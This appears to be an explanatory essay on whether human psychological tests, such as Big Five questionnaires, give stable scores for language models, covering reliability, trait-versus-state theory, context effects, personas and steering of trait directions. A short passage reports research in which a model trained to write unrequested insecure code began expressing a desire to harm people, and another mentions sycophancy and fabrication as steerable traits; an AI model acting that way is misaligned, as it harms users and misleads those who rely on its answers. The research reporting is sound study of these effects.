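# Human Psychological Tests on Language Models: Are the Scores Stable Across Prompts and Contexts?

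## What a psychological test assumes about the person who takes it

A psychological test is a set of questions or tasks that psychologists use to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or extraversion. Psychometrics is the study of how to build such tests and how far to trust their scores. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishing personality profiles and IQ scores for them. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They note a fundamental difficulty with it, since psychometrics assumes that traits are stable but a model's answers change with the prompt and the surrounding text.

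The Big Five Inventory-2, a common personality questionnaire, contains the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Respondents choose one of five answers, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Suppose a forty-year-old woman chooses "agree a little". She can draw on her past and compare herself with people she knows, and she will probably be about as inventive next month as she is today. Her answer is evidence about her, though weak, because she may flatter herself. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave the same statement to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, with the answers lettered A to E and an instruction to respond with a single letter. If GPT-4 answers "D", for "agree a little", this shows at least that this wording, with these options in this order,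 led the model to produce a D on that occasion. Reading the answer as a sign that GPT-4 is inventive, or that it will agree again tomorrow, requires assumptions that psychologists worked out for people.

Some of these assumptions are visible in the test instructions. In a sample questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of test questions, test takers describe themselves as they generally are now, compared with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A chatbot will complete the questionnaire even though it has no sex, age or acquaintances on which to base the comparison.

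### Items, keys and scores

Each statement in such a questionnaire is called an item. The items are meant to measure a construct, a quality that psychologists infer from answers or behaviour because they cannot see it. The IPIP sample questionnaire has fifty items, ten for each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five is the most widely used description of personality. The questionnaire is a self-report, which means that it records what respondents say about themselves rather than what they do.

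"Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed extraversion item because agreeing with it indicates more extraversion, while "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it indicates less. Under the IPIP scoring rule, forward-keyed items are scored from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate", and reverse-keyed items are scored from 5 to 1. The scale score is the sum of the item scores, so a ten-item extraversion scale runs from 10 to 50.

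The mix of keys matters because some respondents have a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Someone who ticks "very accurate" for all ten extraversion items gets 25 points from the five forward-keyed items and 5 from the five reverse-keyed ones, for a total of 30, the middle of the range. Ticking "very inaccurate" ten times also gives 30. Balanced keys therefore prevent this bias from producing a high extraversion score, but it can still produce an average one, and only the separate answers reveal it. Sühr and colleagues warn that a human-looking average from a model can arise this way.

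The IPIP prescribes no fixed item order or number of answer options. According to its guidance to users, such details generally make little difference to research results. This guidance also assumes that respondents react to what a statement means and hardly at all to how it is presented.

### The trait behind the answers

Ten answers add up to a measure of one quantity only if they have something in common, which psychologists usually assume is a cause. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) uses dominance as an example. Dominant people are more inclined than submissive people to agree with items such as "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others", and on this view their dominance causes those answers. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a summary that researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood,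 so a rise in salary raises a person's status, not the reverse. A personality score is supposed to reflect a cause behind the answers, which psychometricians call a latent variable.

In its simplest form the model for one item is a straight line:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer to item i, ξ is the respondent's level of the latent variable, αᵢ is a baseline for the item, and εᵢ is noise. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the latent variable affects the answer. When researchers standardize the answers and the latent variables, and the latent variables are uncorrelated, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the latent variable explains.

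The equation does not require ξ to last. A bad mood on the day of the test could push all ten answers in one direction, and the equation would fit just as well. Psychologists distinguish a trait, which is a relatively lasting disposition, from a state, which is how strongly that disposition shows at one moment in one situation. Showing that a score reflects a trait requires evidence from more than one occasion.

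Borsboom and colleagues also describe two limits on what a good fit between model and data can prove. First, a good fit doesn't prove that the test measures anything. In a demonstration they cite, people tossed coins and the researcher treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly, although the coins had no ability or attitude to measure. Second, a good fit doesn't show how an individual would perform on repeated tries. Suppose people at a given level of intelligence have a 70 per cent chance of solving an item. Each of them might succeed on seven tries out of ten, or seven in ten of them might always succeed while the other three always fail. One round of testing cannot distinguish these cases, because the standard model describes differences between people and not what happens within each person.

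### True score, error and reliability

An older and simpler theory says less about causes and more about noise. Classical test theory splits every score into two parts:

X = T + E (observed score = true score + error)

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score T as the average that a person would obtain over endless repetitions of the same measurement. The error E is whatever separates today's score from that average. Errors sum to nothing in the long run and, under the usual assumptions, have no correlation with true scores. It follows that the variance of the observed scores in a group (their spread, as the average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

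reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

If a group's true scores have a variance of 8 and its errors a variance of 2, reliability is 8/10, or 0.8, so four fifths of the variance in observed scores reflects real differences between people. If the same test is given to a group of very similar people, whose true scores have a variance of only 0.5, and the error variance is still 2, reliability drops to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. It drops only because the people in the second group differ less, since the typical error in a person's score is √2, or about 1.4 points, in both groups.

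Reliability is thus a property of a test in a group. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of university students, who resemble each other more than people of the same age in general do, so the same measure can be less reliable among them. In a group of perfect clones, the true variance would be zero, and so would the reliability, however small the error. This matters for language models because a researcher who tests one model a hundred times has something close to a hundred clones.

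The measured error also depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris insist that no definition is right for every purpose. In their account, the investigator decides which conditions may vary, such as the items, the day, or the person who marks the answers, and the variation these cause counts as error. When a model answers a questionnaire, the conditions could include the exact wording of the prompt. A researcher who holds the wording fixed excludes its effect from the error, so the resulting coefficient does not measure how much the scores vary with it.

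Researchers cannot observe T, so they estimate reliability indirectly. To estimate test-retest reliability, they give the same people the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This method assumes that true scores did not change in between and that practice, fatigue and memory of the first answers did not affect the second set.

Internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a test agree with each other, can be measured in one sitting. One early method splits the test into halves, correlates them, and corrects for each half being shorter than the whole. A correlation of r between halves becomes 2r/(1 + r) for the full test, so 0.6 becomes 0.75. Cronbach's alpha, the usual summary today, extends the idea to all the items at once. Because alpha is calculated from a single sitting, it doesn't capture changes from one occasion to the next. Lee and Harris caution that it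 will probably overstate reliability for anyone who wants to generalise beyond the day of the test.

### Validity and comparison between groups

A test score is valid if it supports the interpretation and predictions that people make from it. Validity therefore depends on how the score is used, so an extraversion score might be valid as a description of sociability but useless for picking good sales staff. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

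Scores that are mostly noise cannot predict much. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that the reliabilities of two measures limit the observed correlation between them, which can be no higher than the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correlation between the test with reliability 0.8 and a perfectly reliable record of behaviour can be at most 0.89. With a reliability of 0.2, the maximum is 0.45, even if the trait completely determines the behaviour.

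But high reliability does not make a score valid. In the classical equation, E contains only what fluctuates from one repetition to the next. Anything that pushes a person's score the same way every time is part of T, even if it has nothing to do with the construct. If some people habitually agree with everything and others habitually disagree, a test with only forward-keyed items would rank them very consistently, by their habit of agreeing. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, perhaps a steady one, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died, because it has no heartbeat to measure.

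Comparing two groups with a test also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If a translated item about inventiveness sounds boastful in one language and neutral in the other, equally inventive people will answer it differently, and a gap between the group averages may come from the translation alone.

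### A different kind of respondent

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The software can pick the most likely candidate every time, so that the same text should always lead to the same answer, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far these draws stray from the most likely candidates. When GPT-4 answers the inventiveness item, the model spreads its probability over the letters A to E and the software draws one.

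The context is everything the model can read when it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the task and the question. A new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones. A run is one repetition of the same prompt to the same model under the same settings. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At this stage it has no fixed character. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and has a recognisable manner. A persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a shy accountant, can replace that manner with another. Users mostly use the model for larger tasks, such as writing a news article. The larger task is the deployment context of any choice the model makes while doing it.

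A model's questionnaire score could therefore describe the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the default assistant, a persona, or a single conversation, whereas a human's score describes the person who answered. Sühr and colleagues list the choice of unit as an open problem in the field, and their own test of measurement invariance shows why the choice matters. They gave GPT-4 the sixty items of the Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times at temperature 1.0, treated each run as a person, and compared the loadings with those from a sample of 470 humans. The inventiveness item had a loading on openness of 0.60 in the human sample and 0.25 in the model's answers. Openness thus explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers to that item among people and about 6 per cent among runs. The analysis excluded eighteen of the sixty items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them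 in every run.

The researchers conclude from this that the item cannot measure the personality of language models. The result is solid evidence against treating repeated runs of a model as if they were different people. It is weaker evidence about differences between models, because a hundred runs of one model share the same weights. If the runs barely differ on a trait, that trait cannot explain much of the variation in their answers.

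They recommend giving up human tests and building new ones for machines. Ye and colleagues keep the human vocabulary, but when they attribute a construct to a model, they mean a systematic pattern in its responses and don't assume an underlying psychological state. This avoids the question of whether a chatbot really has a personality, but it makes stability more important, since a pattern that disappears when someone rewords the prompt is hardly systematic.

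Some of these assumptions are safer than others when a language model takes the test. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the previous sitting, which researchers who retest people can only hope for. It is much less clear that a model has a true score that stays the same across contexts, that rewording a question adds only noise around that score, or that anything like a trait exists before the answers. These assumptions need to be tested. Psychologists also had to test people repeatedly to establish that the qualities behind their answers last.

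## How stable human traits are across time and situations

Psychologists measure how stable personality is with test-retest correlations, which compare people's scores on the same test taken years apart. They call this kind of correlation rank-order stability because it shows how far people keep their places relative to each other. Changes that everyone shares do not affect it, so if a whole generation became more conscientious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

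Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, collected 3,217 test-retest correlations for personality traits from 152 longitudinal studies. For tests taken 6.7 years apart, they estimated an average correlation of 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Correlations were lower over longer intervals.

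If the scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random keep their order from one test to the next with a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That is 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.31 and 77 per cent for 0.74, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So even in the most stable age group, almost a quarter of pairs swap places in under seven years. Measurement error would cause some of these swaps even if nobody changed.

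Later research broadly supports this picture but differs on when stability stops rising. The meta-analysis *Personality stability and change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) pooled newer rank-order data from 178,503 people. Stability again rose through early life, but there was little evidence that it increased after age 25. Several studies have suggested that stability declines after midlife, but *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) notes that others have not found this decline.

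Most of this evidence concerns personality test scores, which can stay stable even when behavior varies between situations. For example, a man could describe himself as outgoing for thirty years and still be silent at half the gatherings he attends.

### The person-situation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel used this possibility to challenge the whole idea of traits. He reviewed studies that had observed the same people in different situations, including 1920s research on honesty and cheating among schoolchildren. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Squaring these figures shows that behaviour in one situation explained at most about 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in behaviour in another.

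The low correlations show that people's rankings on a trait often change between situations. For example, the most talkative person at a party may not be the most talkative in a seminar. If everyone talked less in seminars but the rankings stayed the same, that would not count against general traits. Mischel's supporters, the situationists, concluded that psychologists should study how people react to situations instead of describing them by general traits.

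Some experiments suggested that even trivial features of a situation affect behavior. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics have questioned the validity of such experiments, so this evidence supports the situationist case less strongly than the correlations Mischel reviewed.

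In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that people may differ in their average behaviour, even though each person's behaviour varies. On this view, a single act is a poor measure of a person for the same reason that a single item is a poor test, and averaging over many acts should reveal the differences between people.

William Fleeson tested both positions on the same data. In the three studies of *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001), participants reported on their everyday behaviour for two to three weeks. In this method, called experience sampling, people carry a small device and several times a day rate how extraverted or conscientious they are being at that moment, for instance from 1 to 7.

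The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as emotions vary. But when Fleeson averaged each participant's reports separately for two weeks, the two sets of averages typically correlated at around 0.9. He concluded that the situationists were right about momentary behaviour and their opponents were right about trends. In his account, a personality is a distribution of states with a stable centre. The width of the distribution is also fairly stable, so some people are reliably more changeable than others.

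The correlation of 0.9 was measured over weeks, not decades. It also comes from people's ratings of themselves, so a steady response bias raises it along with any real consistency in behaviour. Trait questionnaires that participants fill in beforehand predict their average reports less closely, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6.

### Two people whose days overlap

A person's behaviour can vary widely while their average stays steady. Suppose Ana's extraversion averages 4.5 on the seven-point scale and Ben's averages 3.5. Both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1 point. Their distributions overlap a great deal, so if each reports once, at a random moment, Ben will report being more extraverted than Ana about 24 per cent of the time.

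If each of them reports 25 times in a week, the spread of a weekly average is only 1/√25, or 0.2 points, and Ben's average will exceed Ana's about once in 5,000 weeks. This assumes that the reports are independent. In practice, a holiday or a bout of flu affects many reports in a row, so reaching the same certainty takes more reports.

### If-then patterns

Averaging treats the difference between Ana's quiet and lively evenings as noise. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that much of this variation is characteristic of the person. They described personality as a set of if-then patterns, in which a particular person regularly behaves a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

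In a 1994 study, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a summer camp and found that the children's profiles of behaviour across situations tended to recur over the summer. For example, two boys could be equally aggressive on average, but one might lash out when other children tease him and take warnings from adults calmly, while the other does the reverse. Among many children like these two, aggression towards peers would not predict aggression towards adults, yet anyone who knew the boys could predict fairly well how each would react. A low correlation between situations therefore does not prove that behaviour lacks order.

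*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from a laboratory study of 186 adult students. They met online in small groups once a week for six weeks and followed a standard programme, so everyone encountered much the same situation. The students rated their Big Five states before and after each session. They also rated the situation on eight dimensions, such as how positive or sociable it seemed. For 28 of the 40 pairs of a state and a perception, the best-fitting statistical model allowed the strength of the link to differ from person to person. For example, one student might become much more outgoing when a conversation feels pleasant, while another hardly changes.

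The students rated themselves and the situation at about the same time, so a passing mood could have affected both ratings. The analysis also shows only that people differ in how their states vary with their perceptions of the situation. To show that these differences last, the researchers would have to estimate each student's pattern again months later and compare the two estimates.

### Trait, situation and error

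Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, puts the stable and the variable parts of behaviour into one equation. It splits a score from a particular occasion into three parts:

Y = τ + σ + ε (observed score = trait + situation + error)

The trait τ is the person's stable level. The situation term σ is how far the person really departs from that level on a given occasion. It includes the person's own way of reacting to situations, and therefore if-then patterns. The error ε is what remains, such as the effect of misreading the question.

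Suppose that in some group the variance of the trait is 3, that of the situation term is 5 and that of the error is 2. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between persons:

ICC = var(τ) / (var(τ) + var(σ) + var(ε)) = 3/10 = 0.3

As a measure of how people are today, however, the same test has a reliability of (3 + 5)/10, or 0.8, because only the error is noise. A questionnaire can thus measure people precisely on the day they take it and still show little about how they will be next month, and researchers cannot tell from Cronbach's alpha whether this is the case. To separate the situation term σ from the error ε, they need at least two measurements on each occasion. The situation term is what the two measurements share beyond the trait, and the error is where they differ. With one score per occasion, researchers can calculate only the sum of σ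 and ε.

The ICC is also the correlation to expect between the same people's scores on two randomly chosen occasions, and this links Mischel's low correlations to Fleeson's high ones. Ana and Ben each have a within-person variance of 1. If people's long-run averages have a variance of one third, the ICC is (1/3)/(4/3), or 0.25. The correlation between two averages of n reports each is then

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

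which is the split-half correction 2r/(1 + r) extended from two parts to any number. For 25 reports it gives 6.25/7, or 0.89. The same people, behaving in the same way, produce a correlation of 0.25 between single moments and 0.89 between weeks.

An ICC of 0.25 is realistic for daily life. Bauditz and colleagues report that earlier experience-sampling studies found ICCs from 0.18 to 0.33 for the Big Five. Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, asked 962 people for four reports a day over six days and found ICCs from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26. So roughly two thirds to five sixths of the variance in momentary self-reports lies within persons. The ICCs were higher in Bauditz and colleagues' standardised group sessions, from 0.29 for extraversion to 0.56 for agreeableness, probably because the situation varied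 less.

Some of the within-person share is measurement error rather than real change. Momentary questionnaires have to be very short. The one in the laboratory study had two items per trait, and the internal consistency of its moment-to-moment agreeableness scores was only 0.41.

### The Reddit corpus

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the within-person share from people's writing. The researchers analysed 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, each of whom contributed one post from each of three forums, for instance one on relationships and one on personal finance. They attributed 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in the users' psychological scores to differences within persons.

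The researchers extracted psychological features from each post in two ways. A program matched words against dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately picked out revealing passages and interpreted them. GPT-4o then used each set of features to answer 171 questionnaire items as if it were the author of the post. The users themselves did not fill in a questionnaire. Each method produced 26 scores per post, covering the Big Five, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC was 0.26 with the dictionary features and 0.28 with the passages, so 74 and 72 per cent of the variance was within persons.

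The resemblance between these figures and the ones from experience sampling is misleading, because chance alone could produce similar values. If the scores were pure noise with variance v, the averages of three scores would still differ from user to user, with a variance of v/3. Treating this as a real difference between people gives a between-person share of (v/3)/(v/3 + v), or 25 per cent. The reported values, 0.25 to 0.31 across scales and methods, are barely higher. Harry and colleagues call their between-person figure a likely upper bound for this reason. In a follow-up, *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) removed the bias for the Big Five and obtained an average ICC of 0.013, which means that only about 1 per cent of the variance was between persons.

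Poor measurement explains this result better than the idea that people have almost no stable personality when they write online. The two methods barely agreed, with their scores for the same trait in the same posts correlating at 0.06 on average. The researchers point to a much higher correlation of 0.71, which they got by comparing the whole profile of 26 scores within each post. But this kind of comparison can give a high correlation even for unrelated posts, since almost everyone scores high on benevolence and low on gambling.

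Harry and colleagues also grouped the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7 per cent of users had posts in at least two. If the types were equally common and each post fell into one at random, the figure would be 97 per cent.

The study's best evidence that the scores are not pure noise is that they differed between forums in sensible ways. Both methods scored posts in a forum about suicide higher on neuroticism than posts in a general one, and posts about personal finance higher on security and achievement. So the scores reflect something in the text, but a post about suicidal thoughts would probably receive a high neuroticism score whoever wrote it. The study has only one score per method and no way to separate situation from error, so it cannot show that 72 to 74 per cent of the variance is psychological state. The experience-sampling studies are much better evidence that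 people vary more within themselves than they differ from each other.

### The wording and order of questions

People's answers to single questions can also depend on the wording. In a comparison that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of a comparable sample said that it should forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing.

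Question order can matter even more. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters from other countries and let them report the news as they saw it. About 36 per cent agreed when this question came first, compared with about 73 per cent when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should give American reporters the same freedom. The usual explanation is that people who had just claimed this freedom for American reporters found it hard to refuse it to communist ones.

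These were single questions about politics, and many respondents may have had no settled opinion on them. Personality scales are less vulnerable to such effects because they add up many items about a familiar subject, which may be why the IPIP's guidance to users is that item order makes little difference. Still, people, like language models, sometimes change their answers when the wording changes. Comparing the two therefore requires examining how large the changes are and whether anything underlying them stays constant.

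People's average behaviour over many occasions stays fairly constant, as does their rank order on those averages. Their characteristic responses to particular situations are probably stable too, though there is less evidence for this. A single act or answer is not stable. Personality questionnaires work around this by asking people what they are generally like, so respondents do the averaging themselves from years of remembered behaviour.

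## How a language model produces an answer and what persists between answers

When a language model answers a questionnaire about what it is generally like, it computes its answers from its weights and the text in its context. In a new conversation, it has no memories of its past to draw on.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a researcher sends a model the IPIP item "Am the life of the party", its answer scale from 1 to 5, and an instruction to reply with one digit. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers transform these lists one after another, combining information from different places in the text. At the end, every token in the vocabulary receives a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

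p(k) = exp(zₖ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/t)

Here t is the temperature, and lowering it makes the most likely token more likely. Some probability goes to tokens outside the scale, such as the first word of a refusal. Researchers can discard these tokens and rescale the probabilities of the five digits so that they add up to 1. The software then draws one digit.

The table gives invented probabilities for this item when it stands alone and when it follows a conversation about a sad poem.

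| Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.35 |
| After the poem | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2.50 |

The expected score is the sum of each digit times its probability. For the first row this is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.10, or 3.35. The model's weights and the item are the same in both rows, and only the preceding text differs.

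In classical test theory's sense of the term, a model has a separate true score for every possible context, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one as the model's own. If ten items all had the probabilities in the table and the researcher asked each in a separate conversation, the total would average 33.5 in the first context and 25 in the second. Random sampling would give each total a standard deviation of about 3 points. Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise but not the 8.5-point gap between the contexts.

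Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, removes the noise but can exaggerate small changes. If a probability of 0.03 moved from 3 to 4 in the first row, the expected score would rise only from 3.35 to 3.38, but the greedy answer would change from 3 to 4.

When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next item, so a few early 4s may make later 4s more likely. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* by asking each item separately. They used greedy decoding and repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options, so the spread in their scores for a given context reflects the order of the options rather than random sampling.

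Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. The software samples the reasoning as well, and it becomes part of the context for the digit. The probability of a 4 is then an average over every line of reasoning r that the model might produce:

P(4 | context) = Σᵣ P(r | context) × P(4 | context, r)

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can assign one digit a probability close to 1 after that reasoning and still give different digits in different runs.

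### What carries over to the next conversation

The weights stay the same between two fresh conversations, so a given context produces the same probabilities in both. Moods, memories and earlier answers do not carry over.

Something like a mood can arise within a conversation, because the earlier text stays in the context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. A new conversation doesn't include that text, so the panic doesn't carry over, whereas a person who panics may stay tense for hours.

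Some chatbot products have a memory feature, which saves notes about the user and adds them to the context of later conversations. The weights do not change, but two users may get different answers to the same test item because of things they wrote weeks earlier. A system prompt can keep answers consistent across conversations. If an operator starts every conversation with an instruction to be cheerful, the answers may stay cheerful for months, until the operator edits the instruction. Developers also replace the weights from time to time, sometimes without changing the product name, so a retest has to use the same version of the model as well as the same prompt.

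In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared the published research with six features that psychologists expect a personality trait to have, and concluded that nothing measured in models fully has any of them. They say a model's fixed architecture could produce a core pattern of responses that holds across contexts, but they find minimal evidence of one.

Fixed weights alone cannot guarantee such a core. One model's expected score on the party item might stay near 3.35 whatever comes before the item, while another's might range from 1.5 to 4.8, even though both models have fixed weights. The way a model's answers depend on context certainly persists, including how much they change with it. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking for stable characteristics of this kind, such as how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts.

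### Who is the respondent?

Since one set of weights can produce many different scores, a researcher has to decide what a score describes. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model (one with no post-training) continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model had to represent what each of them wanted. It could probably complete a personality test as Linda or as David, and neither profile would be the personality of the weights.

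A score for the weights would have to summarise many contexts, and someone has to choose which ones. If half of the relevant contexts resembled the first row of the table and half the second, the average would be about 2.9, which would not describe the model in either kind of context.

The default assistant is the character that answers when nobody has asked for a different one. To measure it, researchers need ordinary conversations without a persona prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company intends for its Claude models, and acknowledges that their behaviour might not always match. The name Claude covers several sets of weights. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) says that each Claude model was produced with a slightly different approach to character training, and uses 300,000 conversations to compare the values that different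 models express.

A prompted persona depends on both the model's weights and the prompt. If a model is told to play a shy accountant, its score shows how it portrays shy accountants. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it is weak evidence of how the model will answer an ordinary user. A score can also measure the model's state at one point in a conversation, in which case it can't be used to predict the model's state in the next one.

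Marks and colleagues think psychological language suits the characters better than the network that generates them. On their view, it makes sense to talk about David's ambitions or the assistant's preferences without attributing either to the network.

### Many perspectives or one character

Kovač and colleagues describe a language model as a superposition of perspectives rather than an individual with its own values and personality. The analogy is to a quantum particle, which has no single state until someone measures it. Their argument starts from the training data, which people wrote from many perspectives, with different values and knowledge. A prompt makes the model take up one of these perspectives, and no prompt is neutral, since even the choice of language affects the cultural values in the answers. Human feedback during post-training does not remove this variety, because it comes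 from many people with different backgrounds. They use "perspective" more broadly than "character" to include perspectives that belong to nobody in particular, such as that of a log file or of code that thousands of people wrote.

They support the theory with experiments on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Its scores on values questionnaires changed after conversations on unrelated topics such as chess.

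Marks and colleagues at Anthropic accept much of this account but give post-training a larger role. According to their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

The evidence for the persona selection model includes some odd results of further training. After researchers trained a language model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts in the training data included explicit requests for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but only the unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author. The persona selection model explains the difference by assuming that training changes how the network represents the Assistant's character.

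The disagreement is easier to see if one treats an answer as a mixture over characters:

expected score = Σ꜀ P(c | context) × (expected score of character c)

Suppose the mixture contains only two characters, a friendly assistant with an expected score of 3.5 on the party item and a melancholy narrator with an expected score of 2.0. If the assistant has a 90 per cent share, the expected score is 3.35. If a conversation about a sad poem reduces the assistant's share to a third, the expected score falls to 2.50. On the superposition view, context can change these shares a great deal. If post-training has created one fairly steady character, the assistant's share should stay high in almost any ordinary conversation.

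Research on models' internals gives some support to both positions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns across these numbers, called directions, that correspond to concepts. Marks and colleagues summarise 2025 work in which Lu and colleagues found a direction they called the Assistant Axis. The default assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. The axis exists before post-training, which suggests that post-training selects a region among characters the model could already represent. But some conversations, particularly emotional ones, moved models away from that region, and their behaviour became less like the assistant's.

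The assistant can contradict itself within one reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the assistant, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if a single character can also give inconsistent answers, the theory does not firmly predict how consistent questionnaire scores should be.

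The persona selection model probably describes current assistants better, because it explains why one character appears by default and why narrow training can change that character broadly. Kovač and colleagues' experiments are more than three years old, so they cannot show how far today's assistants drift. Neither theory predicts the size of the drift, so researchers have to measure it for each model and trait.

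### Trait directions inside the model

If a model contains something that corresponds to extraversion, its answers may reflect more than the surface wording of the items. Researchers can test this by adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs, which is called steering, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Marks and colleagues report that in 2025 Chen and colleagues identified such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and a tendency to make things up. Steering a model along one of these vectors produced the corresponding behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could also strengthen or weaken the vectors.

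Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this for the Big Five in one fairly small model with 8 billion weights. For each trait, they used a language model to write 500 pairs of reactions. The two reactions in a pair were to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. They then looked for features that distinguish the two using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The extraversion feature they selected was active in 429 of the extraverted reactions and 110 of the introverted ones. After a thorough rewording, the counts were 446 and 148, so the feature does not simply detect particular words.

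They tested the features on TRAIT, a set of everyday situations in which a user asks for advice and the possible replies differ in the trait they express. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose a high-trait reply, both under steering and under a persona prompt that describes the desired personality.

| Trait | No intervention | Feature raised / lowered | Persona prompt, high / low |
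|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 76 / 61 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 86 / 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 57 / 21 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 22 / 13 |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 62 / 40 |

Steering moved all five traits in the intended direction, although openness barely changed. At least 94 per cent of the answers remained valid, so the changes did not result from the model losing its ability to answer. With a cruder steering method, only 14 to 28 per cent of the answers on neuroticism were valid. Steering the features also changed the results of a separate test of social skills. Raising extraversion, for example, improved expressive skill and worsened the management of details, a pattern Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with research on people.

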